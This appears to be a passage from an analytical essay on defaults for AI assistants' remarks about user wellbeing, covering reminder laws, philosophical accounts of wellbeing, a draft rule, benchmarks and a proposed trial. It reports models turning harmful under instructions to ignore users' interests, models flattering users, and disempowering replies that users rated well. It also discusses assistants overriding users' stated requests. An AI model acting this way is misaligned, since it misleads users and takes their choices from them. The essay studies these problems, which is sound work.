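California's new act repeals the three-hour reminder without saying when the repeal takes effect. Most Californian bills take effect on the following 1 January, according to GovBuddy. If this one does, users known to be minors will have neither the reminder nor the time limits for the first half of 2027. New York may also go further for minors. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* describes a bill that still needed the governor's approval in June.

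These reminder intervals don't match local norms about rest. China, where the 996 work schedule spread, requires a reminder every two hours, while New York allows operators up to three hours between notices. The laws target emotional dependence, so they mostly don't cover work. China exempts work assistants that don't involve a sustained emotional relationship, so a founder could spend nine hours on a pitch deck without a reminder, while someone telling a chatbot about their day would get one after two hours. California excludes chatbots that employers provide only to their staff.

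The boundary between a tool and a companion is unclear. In California, a companion chatbot is one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). A general-purpose assistant could sometimes fit that description. In China, the companies behind Doubao and Qwen, the two largest consumer AI apps, dealt with the problem by shutting down user-built characters and leaving their ordinary assistants alone. Just Security points out that a writing assistant can still become a confidant.

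A uniform rule applies equally to users of every nationality, and the assistant doesn't have to judge who looks tired or lonely. But it can't distinguish a researcher absorbed in work from someone who has been trying to log off for hours, and neither the Chinese measures nor the Californian act explains its choice of interval. The New York notice is the easiest to defend on the desire account, because it gives users a fact and lets them draw their own conclusions. The Chinese reminder, an unprompted remark that users can ignore, goes a little further. California's limits withhold the service altogether, which Mill would have rejected for adults but not for children, whom he excluded from his principle.

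Some adults may face those limits too. A Californian operator must either determine its users' ages or apply the protections for children to everyone. If it applies them to everyone, it can't relax the time limits for a user until it actually knows that the user is not a child. A 45-year-old night-shift nurse who talks to a chatbot after work could be cut off after an hour because the company chose not to check ages.

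The Chinese and Californian rules are similar on one point. China forbids providers to keep a conversation going when a user asks to leave. California requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from discouraging children from taking breaks or suggesting that they need to come back often. An assistant can follow both rules for users of any age without knowing how much rest anyone should have.

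## Choosing a default when the accounts disagree

An assistant can avoid discouraging breaks even if no one has decided how much rest is good for people. Deciding whether it should mention the founder's 80-hour weeks is harder, because the four accounts of wellbeing favour different replies. The invented scores below, from 0 to 10, show how good three replies might be for the founder on each account. The assistant finishes the deck in all three.

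| Account | Silence | One remark | Pressing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonic | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Desire-satisfaction | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Objective-list | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Capability | 6 | 8 | 3 |

Silence scores highest on the desire account because the founder asked only for slides. Pressing scores highest on the objective-list account, assuming it is the most likely to get the founder to sleep and see friends. One remark scores highest on the other two accounts. On the hedonic account, this is because it lowers the founder's mood only slightly and may lead to a better day. On the capability account, it is because the remark can point out an option and leave the founder free to ignore it.

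The company could follow one account, or act only where the accounts agree. It could also weigh the accounts by how likely each is to be right, or defer to the founder's own idea of what is good for them.

### Adopting one account

The best argument for adopting one account is that people can test the assistant against a stated aim and object if they dislike it, which is much like OpenAI's argument for explicit rules. Hersch argues in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy* that every attempt to guide government policy without a theory of wellbeing covers only part of wellbeing, gives too little guidance, or relies on an unstated theory. A company that names its account at least avoids the last of these problems.

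The main objection is that the account may be wrong, and the company would be imposing it on people who reasonably disagree. Suppose the company gives the desire account a 35% chance of being right, more than any other. If it adopts that account, the assistant stays silent. But the company gives the other three accounts a combined 65% chance, and a remark is better than silence under all of them. Even under the desire account, a remark is only one point worse than silence.

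Some products may not need a general account. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova argues that what "wellbeing" means depends on the context. Hersch replies that a health minister may manage with a narrow idea of it, but a prime minister who divides money between health, education and defence has to compare their effects on people's lives overall. A sleep-tracking app may also manage with a narrow idea, but an assistant that fits work, sleep and friends into one calendar is closer to the prime minister's position.

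### Acting where the accounts agree

The accounts often support the same advice, because some things are good according to all of them. Good health usually makes people feel better, helps them get what they want, appears on many lists of goods and lets them do more. Friends give pleasure, most people want them, nearly every list includes them, and their help can open up new options. Freedom lets people leave a miserable job or pursue what they care about, and the capability account values it directly. A company can therefore have its assistant protect all three without deciding why they matter.

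Hersch reports that the philosopher Tim Taylor calls health a "marker" of wellbeing, whether it is part of wellbeing, a cause of it or only a sign of it. Markers that are only signs are the riskiest to act on. If people who make weekend plans tend to be better off, an assistant that got everyone to make them might not improve anyone's wellbeing.

How far the accounts agree in practice is an empirical question. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) points out that someone who is happy, successful, wise and loved is doing well on any plausible theory. To find out where the theories diverge, researchers need to compare results from a valid measure of each. They have made the most progress in measuring mood, which corresponds to hedonism, and life satisfaction, which corresponds to the whole-life desire theory. The two measures usually agree on what is good for people,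 but a high income raises life satisfaction more than it raises mood. An assistant guided by life satisfaction would therefore have slightly more reason to encourage the founder's hopes of getting rich.

The main objection to a rule that requires all four accounts to agree is that they disagree where the company most needs an answer. On all four, the assistant should finish the deck and correct the forecast, so the rule excludes refusing. But each reply in the table scores highest on at least one account, so the rule can't choose between them.

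A looser rule would accept any reply that is not seriously bad on any account. With a pass mark of 6 on every account, only the single remark passes. The advantage is that each account is applied by its own standard, but somebody still has to set the pass marks. If they are set at 7, no reply passes, and if they are set at 3, silence passes too.

Hersch proposes a compromise that takes one central requirement from each of three families of theory. Something contributes to wellbeing only if the person experiences it, endorses it and is not deceived about it. Hersch compares this to three friends who settle on watching volleyball because one likes ball games, another dislikes physical contact and the third prefers team sports. On this compromise, the founder benefits from pride in a good deck, but not from pride in a bad deck that the assistant praised, or from a night of compulsive work they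 wish they could stop.

The compromise is easy to apply but leaves out a good deal. Hersch accepts that a researcher whose work leads to a cure is no better off for that success unless they learn of it, which many desire theorists and list theorists would dispute. The compromise also excludes the capability account, because options that the founder never takes are not experiences. Hersch offers the compromise as a useful guide for policy, not as the truth about wellbeing, and allows that another might be better.

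### Weighing the accounts

A company's credence in an account is how confident it is, from 0 to 1, that the account is right. It could multiply each account's score for a reply by the company's credence in that account, then add up the results. For the capability account, credence has to mean confidence that it is the right standard for judging the founder's situation, since many of its supporters don't offer it as a theory of what is ultimately good.

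Suppose the credences are 0.25 for the hedonic account, 0.35 for desire, 0.25 for the list and 0.15 for capability. The totals are:

- Silence: 0.25 × 4 + 0.35 × 8 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.15 × 6 = 5.45
- One remark: 0.25 × 6 + 0.35 × 7 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.15 × 8 = 6.65
- Pressing: 0.25 × 5 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.15 × 3 = 4.15

Under this method, the assistant makes one remark, even though the account with the highest credence favours silence. The best argument for the method is that it includes how much is at stake on each account, as well as which reply each account ranks highest. Similarly, a doctor who is unsure between two diagnoses may choose a treatment that works fairly well for both over one that is ideal for the more likely diagnosis but dangerous for the other.

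The company's staff don't have to agree on exact credences. Suppose they become more confident in the objective list and reduce the other credences in proportion. Averaged over the other three accounts, one remark scores about 6.87 and pressing 3.2. If *p* is the credence in the list, pressing wins when:

7*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*) > 6*p* + 6.87(1 − *p*)

This holds only when *p* is above about 0.79. By the same method, silence is the best option only when credence in the desire account is above about 0.70. People with different views about wellbeing could therefore agree on making one remark.

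The result also depends on the scores. If the founder hated the remark so much that its score on the desire account fell from 7 to 3, silence would win by 5.45 to 5.25. A company that carefully surveyed its philosophers on their credences but guessed the scores would have a false sense of precision.

The main objection is that scores from different theories may not be comparable. A hedonist can measure an hour of mild irritation, and a list theorist may be able to judge how bad it is to lose a friend, but neither theory provides a way to compare the two. Finnis, who thinks the basic goods can't be measured against one another, would deny that the objective-list row can contain single numbers.

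The choice depends on how large the differences between scores are on one account compared with another, since adding the same amount to all of an account's scores changes nothing. With the original credences, silence is best if a point on the desire account is worth more than about 4.4 points on the others. Pressing is best only if a point on the list account is worth more than 11. One remark therefore remains the best option despite fairly large errors in the exchange rate between accounts, as long as such a rate exists.

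The company could instead rescale each account so that its best reply scores 1 and its worst 0. Making one remark then scores 0.88, staying silent 0.44 and pressing 0.38. But this assumes that the choice matters equally under every account, whereas a hedonist might think the three replies hardly differ for the founder. Adding another reply, such as refusing to finish the deck, could also change the scale and so the gaps between the original three. The calculation seems more useful for working out what someone would have to believe to justify pressing than for showing that making one remark is correct.

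### Deferring to the person

Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius proposed a form of deference for government policy, which they call pragmatic subjectivism. They argue that policy should promote what the people it is meant to help see as good for them, such as pleasure for a hedonist or excellence for a follower of Aristotle, without assuming any theory of wellbeing. Hersch explains that this means looking at people's "personal welfare values", or what they think matters for how well their own lives go. Haybron and Tiberius consider these values sturdier than mere preferences.

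The best argument for deferring to people's own views of wellbeing is that it respects them, since people should be able to recognise a policy made for their benefit as benefiting them. Haybron and Tiberius also argue that even experts may well be wrong about wellbeing, so people's own views are the best evidence available.

Hersch disputes the claim about evidence, because anyone who says that people are mostly right about their own good needs a standard for telling when they are right, and a method that avoids all theories has no such standard. Hersch makes a similar objection to Daniel Hausman, who treats people's choices as evidence of what is good for them when they know their options, judge well and are trying to benefit themselves. Similar assumptions could justify relying on mood reports instead, and Hausman's approach gives no way to decide between choices and moods when they conflict.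 Hersch adds that deference is redundant where all the theories agree, because any of them would give the same advice.

These objections don't affect the argument from respect, which doesn't require people to be right. But it can also be hard to say which of a person's values concern their own welfare. Suppose again that the founder's company makes cheap water filters. It's unclear whether getting them to people who need them is part of the founder's own good or a concern for others. Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, argues that people rarely need to settle this about themselves. They help their friends and pursue their projects because they think these are worthwhile. Success in such projects makes their lives better, but that isn't why they pursue them. If the assistant asked the founder which of their values concerned their own wellbeing, it would be asking for a distinction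 they had never needed. If it told the founder that the filters would be "so good for you", it would misstate why the founder is making them.

For an assistant, the main objection is more practical. A default applies when the user has said nothing, and the assistant can't defer to views it hasn't heard. In *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, Tiberius holds that people's lives go well to the extent that they succeed by their own values over time, as long as those values suit them emotionally and can be realised together. She says a helper should find out what the person's main values are, how well the person is doing by those values, and whether carrying on the same way will work out in the long run. A helper who doesn't know the person's values can start from what almost everyone values, such as health, pleasure, friendship and security, and proceed cautiously.

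So until the founder says more, deference leads to much the same default as acting where the accounts agree. They diverge once the founder replies. If the founder says they want to spend their thirties on this company, an assistant that defers should help them do that and stop bringing up their working hours.

### When deference should give way

Tiberius allows a helper to discount or override someone's values when four conditions are met: the values are truly harmful, the person can change, the helper has the right relationship with that person, and the helper knows enough about the other three conditions. Whether the relationship is right depends on trust, intimacy, skill in saying difficult things, and how intertwined the two people's lives are.

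An assistant rarely meets these conditions. It may be tactful, and it may know a lot about people in general, which Tiberius thinks can partly make up for a therapist's lack of intimacy with a patient. But it knows little about this founder. Unlike a spouse, it wouldn't share the consequences if the company failed, and the founder may suspect that its makers have ulterior motives. The conditions are stricter for more intrusive help, so they count much more heavily against pressing the point than against making one remark.

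Her hardest example is Joe, a gay evangelical Christian whose church rejects his sexuality. A friend might urge him to join another church. But Joe may be unable to stop believing that he would be damned, or he may not care much about romance, and the advice could make him lose one of the few people he can talk to. An assistant that Joe asked for help with a letter to his pastor would have even less reason than the friend to be confident in that advice.

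In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) separates how strongly people want something from its urgency, meaning how strong a claim they have to others' help in getting it. He imagines someone who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to their god. This person wants the monument more than food, but has a weaker claim to help with building it than to help with getting enough to eat. Scanlon concludes that we seem to judge urgency by an objective standard, though he admits that the reasons for doing so seem inconclusive and may be circular.

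Scanlon's argument concerns help that requires other people to give something up. It matters less when an assistant can draft plans for the monument and a shopping list in the same minute, as it usually can, and more when the assistant has to set priorities. Suppose it manages a small monthly budget for the builder, who tells it to pay for stone first. If it defers completely, it orders the stone without mentioning the empty fridge. If it treats hunger as urgent whatever the builder prefers, it has a reason to point out the lack of food before it spends the money. Scanlon's argument doesn't show that the assistant may buy groceries against the builder's instructions.

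The prospect of lower wellbeing doesn't always count against helping someone, either. In his later lecture, Scanlon considers a person who has good reason to become an artist or a labour organiser, even though it may make their life worse overall. The person can't do it without their friends' help, and Scanlon thinks the friends may have reason to give it, depending on their relationship. An assistant can help the founder build the company on the same grounds, even if its makers think an ordinary job would be better for the founder.

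*Welfare and Rational Care* (Darwall 2002) offers another way to separate a person's good from their values, defining what is good for someone as what one should want for them insofar as one cares about them. A depressed person may prefer to stay in bed, admit that an evening with friends would be better for them, and ask why that matters. Anyone who cared about them would want them to have the evening with friends. If such a user asks an assistant to cancel the evening, an assistant that defers to their values would cancel it without comment, while one that defers to their view of their own good would have a reason to first remind them that they said the evening would be better for them. A company that chooses deference has to specify which kind it means.

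Darwall's definition doesn't settle which things are good. In one of his examples, a novelist happily believes that a book has sold 10,000 copies when it has sold only 12. Two people who care about that person could know all the facts and still disagree about whether the belief is good for the novelist. OpenAI's test of whether people would feel reassured if a loved one turned to ChatGPT has the same limitation.

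### What two AI proposals recommend

Laukkonen and colleagues, in their *Positive Alignment* paper of May 2026, deliberately leave the choice of account open. They describe hedonic, desire, objective-list and perfectionist theories and recommend combining them. In their example, developing virtues helps people achieve meaningful goals, which in turn brings satisfaction and happiness. That may often be true, but the founder's case is difficult because the company might be a real achievement and still make the founder miserable.

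One proposal is to make flourishing "user-authored" where the theories conflict, meaning that people and communities decide what the assistant should aim at. Some people could choose an assistant that only follows instructions, and others one that supports their long-term development. The proposal compares this to hiring a lawyer or a doctor, whose judgement clients want but whose advice they can decline. It also calls for models to express uncertainty and point out trade-offs, since an assistant that always sounds sure becomes an authority.

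Some of Laukkonen and colleagues' technical suggestions are hard to reconcile with this. They propose that memory could help an assistant put people's long-term projects and considered values ahead of "impulsive requests". Unless the founder has chosen that order, an assistant that treats a 2 a.m. request as impulsive is setting some of the founder's priorities for them. They recognise the difficulty and leave open when an assistant may resist what a user says they want.

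The wellbeing chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) separates three questions: which understanding of wellbeing an assistant should follow, what data can stand in for it, and what role users' preferences should play. This is useful because a developer could accept an objective list and still let preferences decide what the assistant does about it. The chapter also recommends drawing on people's lived experience and on experts in each area where people use assistants. An expert on sleep could improve the scores in the first table, but that expertise doesn't show how much sleep matters compared with the companionship.

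### Whether deference is neutral

Deferring to users may not be neutral, even though the assistant doesn't take sides between, for example, a hedonist and a monk. In an essay for the Happier Lives Institute, Plant argues that only the life-satisfaction theory, or the whole-life desire theory that matches it, lets people decide for themselves what makes their lives go well. A company whose assistant always defers may therefore be treating that theory as true without admitting it.

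We can test this with a case where deference and the desire account give different results. Suppose the founder says, "These hours are bad for me, but the filters are worth it." On an unrestricted desire account, success with the filters benefits the founder because they want it so much. An assistant that defers to the founder's view of their own good should treat the hours as a harm the founder has chosen to accept. It would still finish the deck, but it wouldn't tell the founder that the night was good for them.

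Suppose another user believes that prayer is good for people because God made them for it, whether or not they want to pray. A desire theorist thinks this user is mistaken about why prayer is good for them. An assistant that defers can help them make time for prayer without taking a position. An assistant built on the desire account would probably write the same timetable, but it would explain differently why prayer is good for the user.

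The results differ more when someone says they have no idea what would be good for them. A theory of informed desire still gives an answer in principle, namely whatever that person would want if they knew more. An assistant that defers to the person's own view has no view to defer to yet, so it has to ask questions or fall back on what nearly everyone values.

Deference is therefore close to the desire account but distinct from it, because it is a view about who should decide. People can accept it without giving up their theory of wellbeing. A hedonist may think the founder is wrong to care so much about achievement and still agree that an assistant shouldn't overrule the founder.

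But letting users decide isn't neutral either. The assistant's replies will usually match those of the whole-life desire account. This default gives the final say to the user rather than the user's family. It also leaves some people worse off by the standards of every other account, because some users will be wrong about their own good and the assistant will help them anyway. Letting users decide is one example of the choice between values that Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge is "inescapable" in designing an AI system when those values are fundamentally opposed.

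A company can limit the harm from users' mistakes by having the assistant defer most when mistakes are easiest to undo. If the founder is wrong about one late night, they can go to bed earlier tomorrow, so the assistant can accept their answer at once. It has more reason to check before spending someone's food money, even if that person's views about a good life are clear.

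## Writing the default and testing it

If an assistant is to accept the founder's answer about one late night but check before it spends someone's food money, its written defaults have to spell out that difference. "Care about the user's long-term wellbeing" is too vague, because a model could fit that description whether it never mentioned sleep or mentioned it every hour.

### What the text has to settle

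| Matter to settle | Too vague to test | Specific enough to test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers a remark | "The user seems overworked" | The user has described long hours and something the hours put at risk |
| How to word it | "Be supportive" | One sentence after the finished work, giving a fact or an option |
| How often it may recur | "Don't nag" | Once, unless the user returns to the subject or reports something new |
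| Whether help continues | "Balance care and helpfulness" | The assistant always completes the task, to its usual standard |
| What people can switch off | "Respect preferences" | Users and operators can stop the remarks, but operators can't have the assistant mislead users |
| What the assistant remembers | "Remember what matters" | "No remarks about hours", and not "works too much" |

The trigger needs two pieces of evidence because the time of day and the number of hours are each weak evidence alone, as Claude's bedtime messages at 8:30 in the morning showed.

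A firm that sells presentation software can fairly switch off remarks about sleep, since its customers came for help with slides, but it has no such reason to make the assistant praise a deck with an error in it. The default should therefore treat remarks about how people live separately from honesty about their work.

If the assistant stores a note that the founder "works too much", the note could influence every later reply, and an employer who runs the account might read it. Storing only the refusal avoids both problems, but then the assistant can't notice that someone is planning a fourth retreat in a row. A company that values friendship for its own sake will therefore want the assistant to store more than a company that cares only about users' stated wishes would.

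Crises need their own rule. Anthropic runs a small classifier on Claude.ai conversations that detects signs of suicidal thoughts and triggers a banner with helplines. Many false alarms are tolerable there because someone could die if the classifier misses a case. That reasoning doesn't apply to a user who is working on slides at 2 a.m.

### A draft rule

The following draft covers overwork, solitude and unconventional choices:

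> Finish the task to your usual standard. Remark on the user's wellbeing only in the cases below, once, in one sentence, after the work. Give a fact or an option, and don't describe the user's feelings or character. If the user declines or ignores the remark, drop the subject until they return to it or report something new. On overwork, remark if the user mentions long hours and something the hours endanger, such as a morning meeting or their health. A late hour is not enough. On solitude, remark if the user says they miss people or wish they could face them. Otherwise, ask only what the task calls for, such as whether to leave any invitation open. On unconventional choices, remark if a step is hard to undo or if the plan fails on the user's own figures, but never because few people live this way.

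Under this rule, the founder with a meeting at nine gets one sentence and the absorbed researcher gets none. The frightened employee gets none either, because those long hours protect the job. That is a weakness, since the employee might have welcomed an offer to draft a message to the manager. The draft leans towards the desire-satisfaction account because most of its triggers depend on something the user has said. Each account would amend it differently:

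| Account | Overwork | Solitude | Unconventional choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonic | Remark on signs of low mood, and leave people alone if they are enjoying the night | Remark if earlier time alone went badly | Suggest a trial period to anyone who hasn't lived this way before |
| Desire-satisfaction | Remark only if the hours threaten an aim the user has stated | No change | Remark only if a step blocks another of the user's aims |
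| Objective-list | Remark on very long hours even if the user is content | Remark after months without friends, even if the user doesn't miss them | Ask about any listed good that the plan leaves out |
| Capability | Ask whether the user could stop, and offer help if they can't | Word refusals so that friends will ask again | Name any step that closes a way back, and a way to keep it open |

Developers can check whether a model follows the rule before they agree on which account is right. They can send it the founder's request with and without the morning meeting. If remarks appear equally often in replies to both versions, the written trigger isn't controlling the behaviour. They can also count how often the model repeats a remark after the user has said no.

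Getting a model to follow such a rule may be hard, because training for one trait affects others. Anthropic had three models continue real conversations in which an older Claude might have been flattering the user. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately in 37% of cases and Opus 4.5 in 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, and found in testing that users could find the pushback excessive.

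### The base-rate problem

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 late-night sessions belong to people who would, on reflection, want a remark about their hours. A trigger prompts the remark in 80% of those sessions and in 20% of the others. It produces 0.8 × 50 = 40 welcome remarks and 0.2 × 950 = 190 unwelcome ones. Only about one remark in six is welcome, even though the trigger classifies 80% of each group correctly.

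The company could make the trigger stricter, for instance by requiring the user to mention both the hours and a risk. The figures below for this stricter trigger assume it catches 40% of the people who want a remark and misfires on 2% of the rest.

| Policy | Welcome remarks | Unwelcome remarks | People who wanted a remark and got none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remark in every session | 50 | 950 | 0 |
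| Original trigger | 40 | 190 | 10 |
| Stricter trigger | 20 | 19 | 30 |
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The stricter trigger removes nine-tenths of the unwelcome remarks and half of the welcome ones.

The assistant could also ask a user once whether they want to hear about their hours, and remember the answer. Suppose the 1,000 sessions come from 200 people who each work late five times, and ten of them want remarks. If the original trigger fires on the same people every night, it will pick out 8 of the ten and 38 of the other 190. Asking each of them once would give the 38 one unwelcome question instead of five unwelcome remarks. The 8 who say yes would get a useful remark on each of the other four nights.

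If the trigger misfires at random instead, more people will get the unwelcome question, about 128 of the 190 over the five nights (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). That is still fewer than 190 interruptions, but it's a much smaller improvement. A company therefore needs to know whether its trigger keeps misjudging the same users, such as people who always joke about being tired.

Which trigger is better depends on the account of wellbeing. On the earlier figures, an unwelcome remark lowers mood by one point for ten minutes, and an earlier night raises it by one point for ten hours. If half of the welcome remarks lead to an earlier night, the original trigger gains 200 point-hours and loses about 32, while the stricter one gains 100 and loses about 3, so a hedonist should prefer the original. A desire theorist who counts each welcome remark as +1 and each unwelcome one as −1 gets −150 for the original and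 +1 for the stricter trigger, and so should prefer the stricter one.

An objective-list theorist would also dispute the figure of 50, because it counts people who would, on reflection, want a remark, which is the informed-desire standard. Someone who is losing all their friends and would never want to hear about it counts as a false alarm in this table, but may be someone a list theorist wants to reach.

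Nobody knows what share of late-night users would want a remark. A company could estimate it by asking a random sample of consenting users, a day or two later, whether they would have wanted one. The sample must include people who didn't get a remark, or the company won't find out how often it stayed silent when a remark was wanted.

### Tests that favour their own default

A team that adopts the hedonic account will naturally test its default by measuring mood. A team that adopts the desire account will look at ratings, or at what people endorse after thinking it over. For an objective list, the obvious test is to score each area of life, such as health and friendship. For the capability account, it is to check whether people can still do things without the assistant and still have real choices.

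Each default can therefore pass a test based on its own account of wellbeing. Suppose the objective-list version gets people to see their friends twice as often, but annoys them so much that most would like to switch it off. Its team would report a success because the domain scores improved, while a team that had built the desire version would call the same result a failure. To avoid this, a company can choose its measures before its default and publish all the results, including the bad ones.

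The public benchmarks, which score models on a fixed set of tests, carry assumptions of the same kind. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark for Gloo, a technology company that works with faith groups, and Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) has newer results. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether assistants leave people in charge of their own lives. Building Humane Technology, a public benefit corporation, made HumaneBench (Rumage, 2025). *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), describes the newest and largest benchmark.

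| Benchmark | Design | Newest results | Account it mostly presupposes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flourishing AI | 1,229 questions about seven areas of life, with AI judges for the open answers | June 2026, 36 models: the best score 83 to 84 out of 100 | Objective-list |
| HumanAgencyBench | 500 simulated requests for each of six behaviours, with an AI judge deducting points | 2025, 25 models: averages from 24% (asking clarifying questions) to 42% (not manipulating users' values) | Capability, with some informed desire |
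| HumaneBench | 800 scenarios, run normally and with instructions to ignore people's interests | 2025, 15 models: 67% turned harmful under those instructions | A list of eight principles |
| ImpactBench | 809 behaviours, tested in conversations of up to six turns with simulated users | October 2026, ten models: good behaviour present in 68.7% of tests, bad behaviour absent in 53.1% | Objective-list, with many capability items |

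### What the benchmark scores depend on

The Flourishing AI Benchmark covers the six areas that VanderWeele and colleagues use, plus faith. The overall score is a geometric mean, the seventh root of the product of the seven scores, so one weak area lowers the result more than it would lower a plain average. OpenAI's o3 led the first round with 72 overall but scored 43 for faith. Without the faith score, its overall score would have been about 78.

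Gloo also scores the models from a Christian worldview, using the same seven areas. In June, every model scored lower overall this way, by 4 points for GPT-5.2 and 19 for Claude Opus 4.5, and the average for faith dropped from 80 to 50. Gloo reads this as evidence that models lean towards secular answers. It also shows that naming an area "faith" does little to define a good answer, since the two sets of judges expect different things under that heading.

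Most of the benchmark's questions have set answers, and many come from exams in subjects such as anatomy and philosophy. A model can answer anatomy questions well without improving anyone's health. Some scores are also unstable. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the set-answer questions about character fell from 83% in December to 37% in June, although Gloo had kept its test configuration the same.

Two benchmarks can reward opposite replies. Suppose a user asks whether to quit their job and says they will do whatever the assistant tells them. Sturgeon and colleagues deduct points if the assistant makes the decision. Hilliard and colleagues give the minimum score to a reply that is useless because it defers or doesn't answer. An assistant that lays out the considerations and leaves the choice to the user could do well on the first benchmark but badly on the second, if the judge decides that leaving the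 choice to the user made the reply useless.

Sturgeon and colleagues also have a test that resembles Rawls's grass-counter example. A simulated user must choose between a very odd value they hold, such as caring about palindromes, and an ordinary benefit such as money. The model passes if it helps the user act on the odd value. Anthropic's models supported agency best overall but came last on this test, with 25%, while Meta's came first, with 56%. These models are now old, but the test is worth repeating on new ones because it directly measures whether an assistant steers people back towards conventional lives. The test relies on the desire account, since the palindromes matter only because the user cares about them.

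According to ForkLog, only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 kept up their good behaviour in HumaneBench when instructions pressured them to drop it. An operator could write the same kind of instruction into a product, so a company should test its default with the wellbeing remarks switched off. The sentence about sleep should disappear, but the warning about the revenue forecast should stay.

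Models did worst on ImpactBench's tests of learning and skill development, showing the desired behaviour in 45.9% of them and avoiding the harmful behaviour in only 16.3%. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues count it as harmful to complete a student's task without teaching anything. That standard makes sense for a student, but under it, completing the founder's pitch deck would count as a failure.

Longer conversations reveal behaviour that single replies would miss. In one, a model offered a user a balanced way to think about a job offer, but when pressed for an answer, told them to turn it down. A desire theorist might reply that the user got what they asked for. The simulated users push hard on purpose, so the scores don't measure how often models behave this way in ordinary use. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* adds that passing a test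 of support for agency doesn't show that users become more autonomous. Outside experts who reviewed the conversations often disagreed with one another about particular behaviours, which suggests some of the definitions need work.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Studies of real use avoid the problem of invented users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They call an interaction disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, or leads them to make value judgements that aren't really their own or act against their values. Transcripts seldom show a person's values, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the *potential* for disempowerment, such as when a user hands over a moral decision.

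Severe potential was rare. Anthropic, where two of the researchers worked, reports it in about one conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software. The base-rate problem affects these figures too. If the classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for most of the severe cases involving beliefs. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

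Their definition is close to the informed-desire account, because the standard is each person's own values. They count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if the person needs the skill to see their situation accurately or to act on their values. Someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered. By that standard, a founder who can't build a financial model without the assistant may not be either. Under ImpactBench, the lost skill would be more likely to count as a harm.

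The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Among conversations with signs that the harm had happened, ratings were below average when users had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". Ratings were still above average when users had come to believe something false and seemed to act on it.

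A company that tests its default with ratings would therefore approve many of these exchanges. It would catch some when users expressed regret, but users would keep approving of exchanges that left them with false beliefs nobody corrected. Part of the drop in ratings is unsurprising, though, because the researchers used expressions of regret to identify some of the harm. Users also choose which conversations to rate, nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply, and some may want to hand over decisions.

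Sharma and colleagues then tested whether ordinary training would correct the problem. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and used a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each. Choosing from more replies barely changed how often the chosen one was disempowering. A company that wants fewer disempowering replies will have to aim for that directly.

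### A trial that could separate the accounts

Transcripts can't show what happens to people after they close the conversation. Anthropic suggests interviews, studies across many conversations and randomised trials. The trial below would compare defaults for overwork.

Researchers recruit adult volunteers who regularly use an assistant for work late at night. They randomly assign each person to one of five versions. One version stays silent, and each of the other four follows the draft rule as amended to fit one of the four accounts. Every version finishes the task, points out errors and handles crises in the same way. Participants can switch the remarks off at any time, but the researchers still count those who do in their original group. Excluding them would remove the people most irritated by a version from that version's results.

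The researchers take the same measurements in every group, at the start, after one month and after six months:

- mood, from short questions at random times over a week
- endorsement, by showing people a fair summary of how their assistant behaved and asking whether they would choose it again
- sleep, health and time with friends, partly from wearable devices if people agree
- capability, from a work task done without the assistant and questions about whether they could take a particular afternoon off, and what would stop them

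Six months gives the novelty time to fade, as much of it did within four weeks in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

At the end, participants also read descriptions of all five versions and pick one to keep. If most people in every group pick the version they already had, their choices are better evidence of habit than of which version is good for them.

| Account | Its default has failed if, after six months | The account itself looks weaker if |
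| --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonic | Mood is better during conversations but no better over the week | Mood is better, but most people reject the default once they learn how it works |
| Desire-satisfaction | People wish the assistant had told them something it left out | People in each group endorse whichever default they happened to get |
| Objective-list | People sleep no more and see friends no more than with silence | They do both, but neither enjoy nor value the change |
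| Capability | People can do no more alone and are no freer to stop | They have more options, but hardly use them and gain nothing else |

The trial would test Reichlin's prediction that most people come to value goods such as friendship. It would also show a company how much mood, sleep or independence its users give up under the default it prefers. No result would refute an account outright, because a list theorist can insist that friendship is good even for people who still don't care for it after six months.

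The trial would have to be large. Comparing four versions with silence on four outcomes takes 16 tests, so each test needs a strict threshold for significance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group is:

*n* = 2 × (2.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 2,900

If 30% drop out, the researchers must recruit nearly 21,000 people across the five groups. That may still be too few. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, blocking AI assistants altogether had an effect on loneliness only about as large as the one this sample is meant to detect, and one sentence about sleep will probably do less. If a remark helps one recipient in six by 0.3 standard deviations and does nothing for the others, the average effect is 0.05, and the trial needs four times as many people.

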